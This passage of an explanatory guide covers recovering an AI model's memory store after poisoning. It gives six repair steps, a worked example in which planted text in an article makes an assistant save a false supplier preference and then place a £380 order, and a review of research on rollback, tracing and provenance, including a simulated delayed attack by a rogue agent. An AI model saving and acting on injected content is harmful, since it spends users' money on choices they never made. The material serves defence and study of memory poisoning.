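1. **Stop writes.** Turn off automatic saving and background summaries, and suspend purchases and other actions. Otherwise the assistant may copy or act on the false record during the repair.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the store, its history, the relevant chats and the log of actions to a place the assistant can't read. ChatGPT users should do this before deleting anything, because even OpenAI's support staff can't restore a deleted chat.
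3. **Find the first bad entry.** Sort the records on the subject by date and open the chat or document behind the earliest. The entry that the user noticed may be a later copy.
4. **Trace everything derived from it.** Look for summaries, other memories, saved procedures and actions. If the software logged what the model read each time it wrote a record, it can follow those links. Without such a log, someone has to review everything written after the first bad entry.
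5. **Restore or rebuild.** Go back to an earlier copy of the store, or delete the false records and rewrite the mixed ones from good sources. In either case, delete or block the original document and chat so that the memory writer doesn't save the false claim again.
6. **Test in new conversations.** Ask related questions in several different ways, and check that the assistant still knows the true facts.

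The evidence copy contains whatever the user wanted to erase, so it needs restricted access and an expiry date.

For the last step, ChatGPT users can open a temporary chat with personalization on, which reads the store without changing it, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The test questions should be about the subject of the false memory, because planted memories rarely affected unrelated conversations in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments.

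A few normal answers are weak evidence that a memory is gone. If a leftover copy affects one answer in ten, the chance that five test answers all look normal is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 answers, it falls to 4%. The tester should also repeat the questions after the next background update, in case the assistant has written the memory again.

### A false supplier preference

Suppose Tom buys packaging for his employer, and his assistant can place small orders by itself. On day 3 it summarizes an article about box suppliers. Text planted in the article leads the assistant to save a preference Tom never expressed.

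| Day | What the assistant saved | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom can spend £400 a month on boxes | Yes |
| 3 | Tom prefers Supplier X | No |
| 5 | Deliveries must arrive before 3 pm | Yes |
| 10 | Summary: Tom prefers Supplier X, spends up to £400 a month and needs deliveries before 3 pm | Partly |
| 12 | Invoices go to Priya in accounts | Yes |
| 14 | Ordered £380 of boxes from Supplier X | Yes, but the false preference caused the order |

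On day 15, Tom sees the bill and wonders why his assistant chose such an expensive supplier. He has three ways to repair the memory store.

| Repair | Is the false preference gone? | True records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry from day 3 | No, the summary still contains it | None |
| Trace and repair its descendants | Yes, if the trace is complete | None |
| Restore the copy from day 2 | Yes | The delivery rule, the invoice rule and the order |

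Deleting the first entry changes very little, because the retriever can still supply the summary from day 10 and the order from day 14 the next time Tom needs boxes.

Tracing the false entry leads to the summary and then to the order. The assistant can then rewrite the summary using only the records from days 1 and 5. It should keep the record of the order, marked as a mistake, because Tom needs it to return the boxes. If the software never logged that the summary drew on the false entry, the trace stops at that entry, and Tom is no better off than if he had only deleted it.

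Restoring the store to its day 2 state removes every copy of the false preference without having to trace them, but it also removes two useful rules and the record of the order. To recover these, Tom could have the assistant reread his chats since day 2. He would need to leave out the chat about the article, or the assistant might save the false preference again.

None of these repairs cancels the order. Tom still has to contact the supplier.

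### What rollback loses and what it brings back

The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more good memories a rollback loses. If an assistant saves 200 good memories a month, going back 12 days loses about 80 of them, and going back three months loses 600. Tom could check 80 memories by hand and restore the good ones, but he probably wouldn't check 600.

In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies the whole store each time the assistant writes to it. Restoring a version discards all the later ones, so Tom would have to export the latest version first to keep his two rules.

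ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the supplier". Its first choice was the right version for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on a second benchmark. (The 33.4% is from the study's results table; its text gives 39.4%.) The software should therefore show Tom the date and contents of a version before restoring it.

Restoring the store worked much better than telling the model to ignore later events. On LoCoMo questions about the earlier period, a Llama model scored 36.1% after the store was restored and 2.3% with only the instruction. Su and colleagues also describe Vertex AI, a Google service for developers that keeps a separate history for each memory. Tom could use it to restore one record without losing the others, but he would have to repair the summary separately.

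Rollback can also undo a deletion. If Tom's home address was in the store on day 2 and he deleted it on day 8, restoring day 2 brings it back. The survey, most of whose authors work at the memory software company MemTensor, proposes a rule against this:

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Mₜ₀ is the store at the earlier time t₀, L selects the part the assistant can use, and Pₜ removes whatever the user has since deleted and applies the current access rules. For deletion, the survey proposes that the tester choose a maximum probability ε in advance. The system passes if a specified range of test questions exposes the deleted content with probability at most ε. Both requirements are proposals, and the survey doesn't report a system that meets them.

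### How long repairs last

Researchers have tested tracing, rollback and LinEra's encryption separately, all in simulations. None of these studies tested the six steps together.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares repair methods on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, a false or outdated memory had led an agent to a wrong answer. The researchers identified the faulty memories for every method, so the test leaves out the difficult work of finding them.

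Their method follows recorded links from the faulty memory to the claims, plans, actions and other memories that relied on it. It keeps anything that another source supports and reruns only the affected steps that the answer depends on. After each successful repair, they asked the last question again using the repaired store. The "still fixed" column is the share fixed at first multiplied by the share that didn't fail again.

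| Repair | Fixed at first | Failed again | Still fixed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Empty the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Trace, then rerun the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a language model decide what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun all the steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

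Wang and colleagues emphasize the 85.3% result, the best among the main methods they compared. But a language model's judgment produced more repairs that lasted, and rerunning every step produced the most, at four times the cost of the selective method. Outdated records were the hardest to fix. With selective reruns, 78.1% of repairs to these records failed when the agent got the same question again.

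The experiment also provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The method checked 143 derived memories that a faulty memory might have affected, classified 141 as independently supported, and quarantined none. It accepts a derived memory if at least one of its sources is sound. Tom's summary from day 10 has two sound sources, the budget and the delivery rule, so the method would apparently leave it in the store with the false preference included. A builder could avoid this by checking each statement in a summary separately.

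Other tests found that repairs often damage good memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), the false content was gone after 86.3% of repairs, but only 56.1% removed it and also kept the good memories the agent needed. *memorywire* (2026) reports on PurgeBench, a test by the same developers that plants 30 false entries in a store and scores the recovery as

(harmonic mean of E and U) × R

E measures how much of the poison the repair removes, U measures how much useful memory it keeps, and R measures how well it prevents the poison from returning. Doing nothing and emptying the store both score zero. A set of OWASP detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false facts. Repairs that used each entry's recorded source did best, although the developers were testing their own format.

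### Lowering trust doesn't remove a memory

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a free program that stores memories on the user's own computer and lets several AI tools share them. It saves four provenance fields with each memory:

- **created_by** names the agent that wrote it.
- **source_protocol** records how that agent connected to the store.
- **trust_score** is the agent's trust score when it wrote the memory.
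- **provenance_chain** lists every change, with the time and the agent responsible.

If one of Tom's tools turned out to be compromised, he could use these fields to list everything it had written. But they don't identify the memories that a summary drew on. If one tool saved the false preference and another wrote the summary, the fields wouldn't link the summary to the preference.

Bhardwaj used synthetic agents and memories to simulate a delayed attack, in which an agent behaves normally for 100 operations and then starts adding contradictory content. Bhardwaj reports that the agent's trust score fell by 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249. The results table lists 0.902 as the score of benign agents, so the 72% may be the difference between the attacker and benign agents rather than a drop in the attacker's own score.

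When an agent's trust score drops below 0.3, the program stops it from writing or deleting memories, but the false memories it has already saved stay in the store. Bhardwaj suggests using the provenance fields to isolate them but didn't test this. Each memory also keeps the trust score its writer had when it saved the memory, so the attacker's first false memories may look as trustworthy as its genuine ones.
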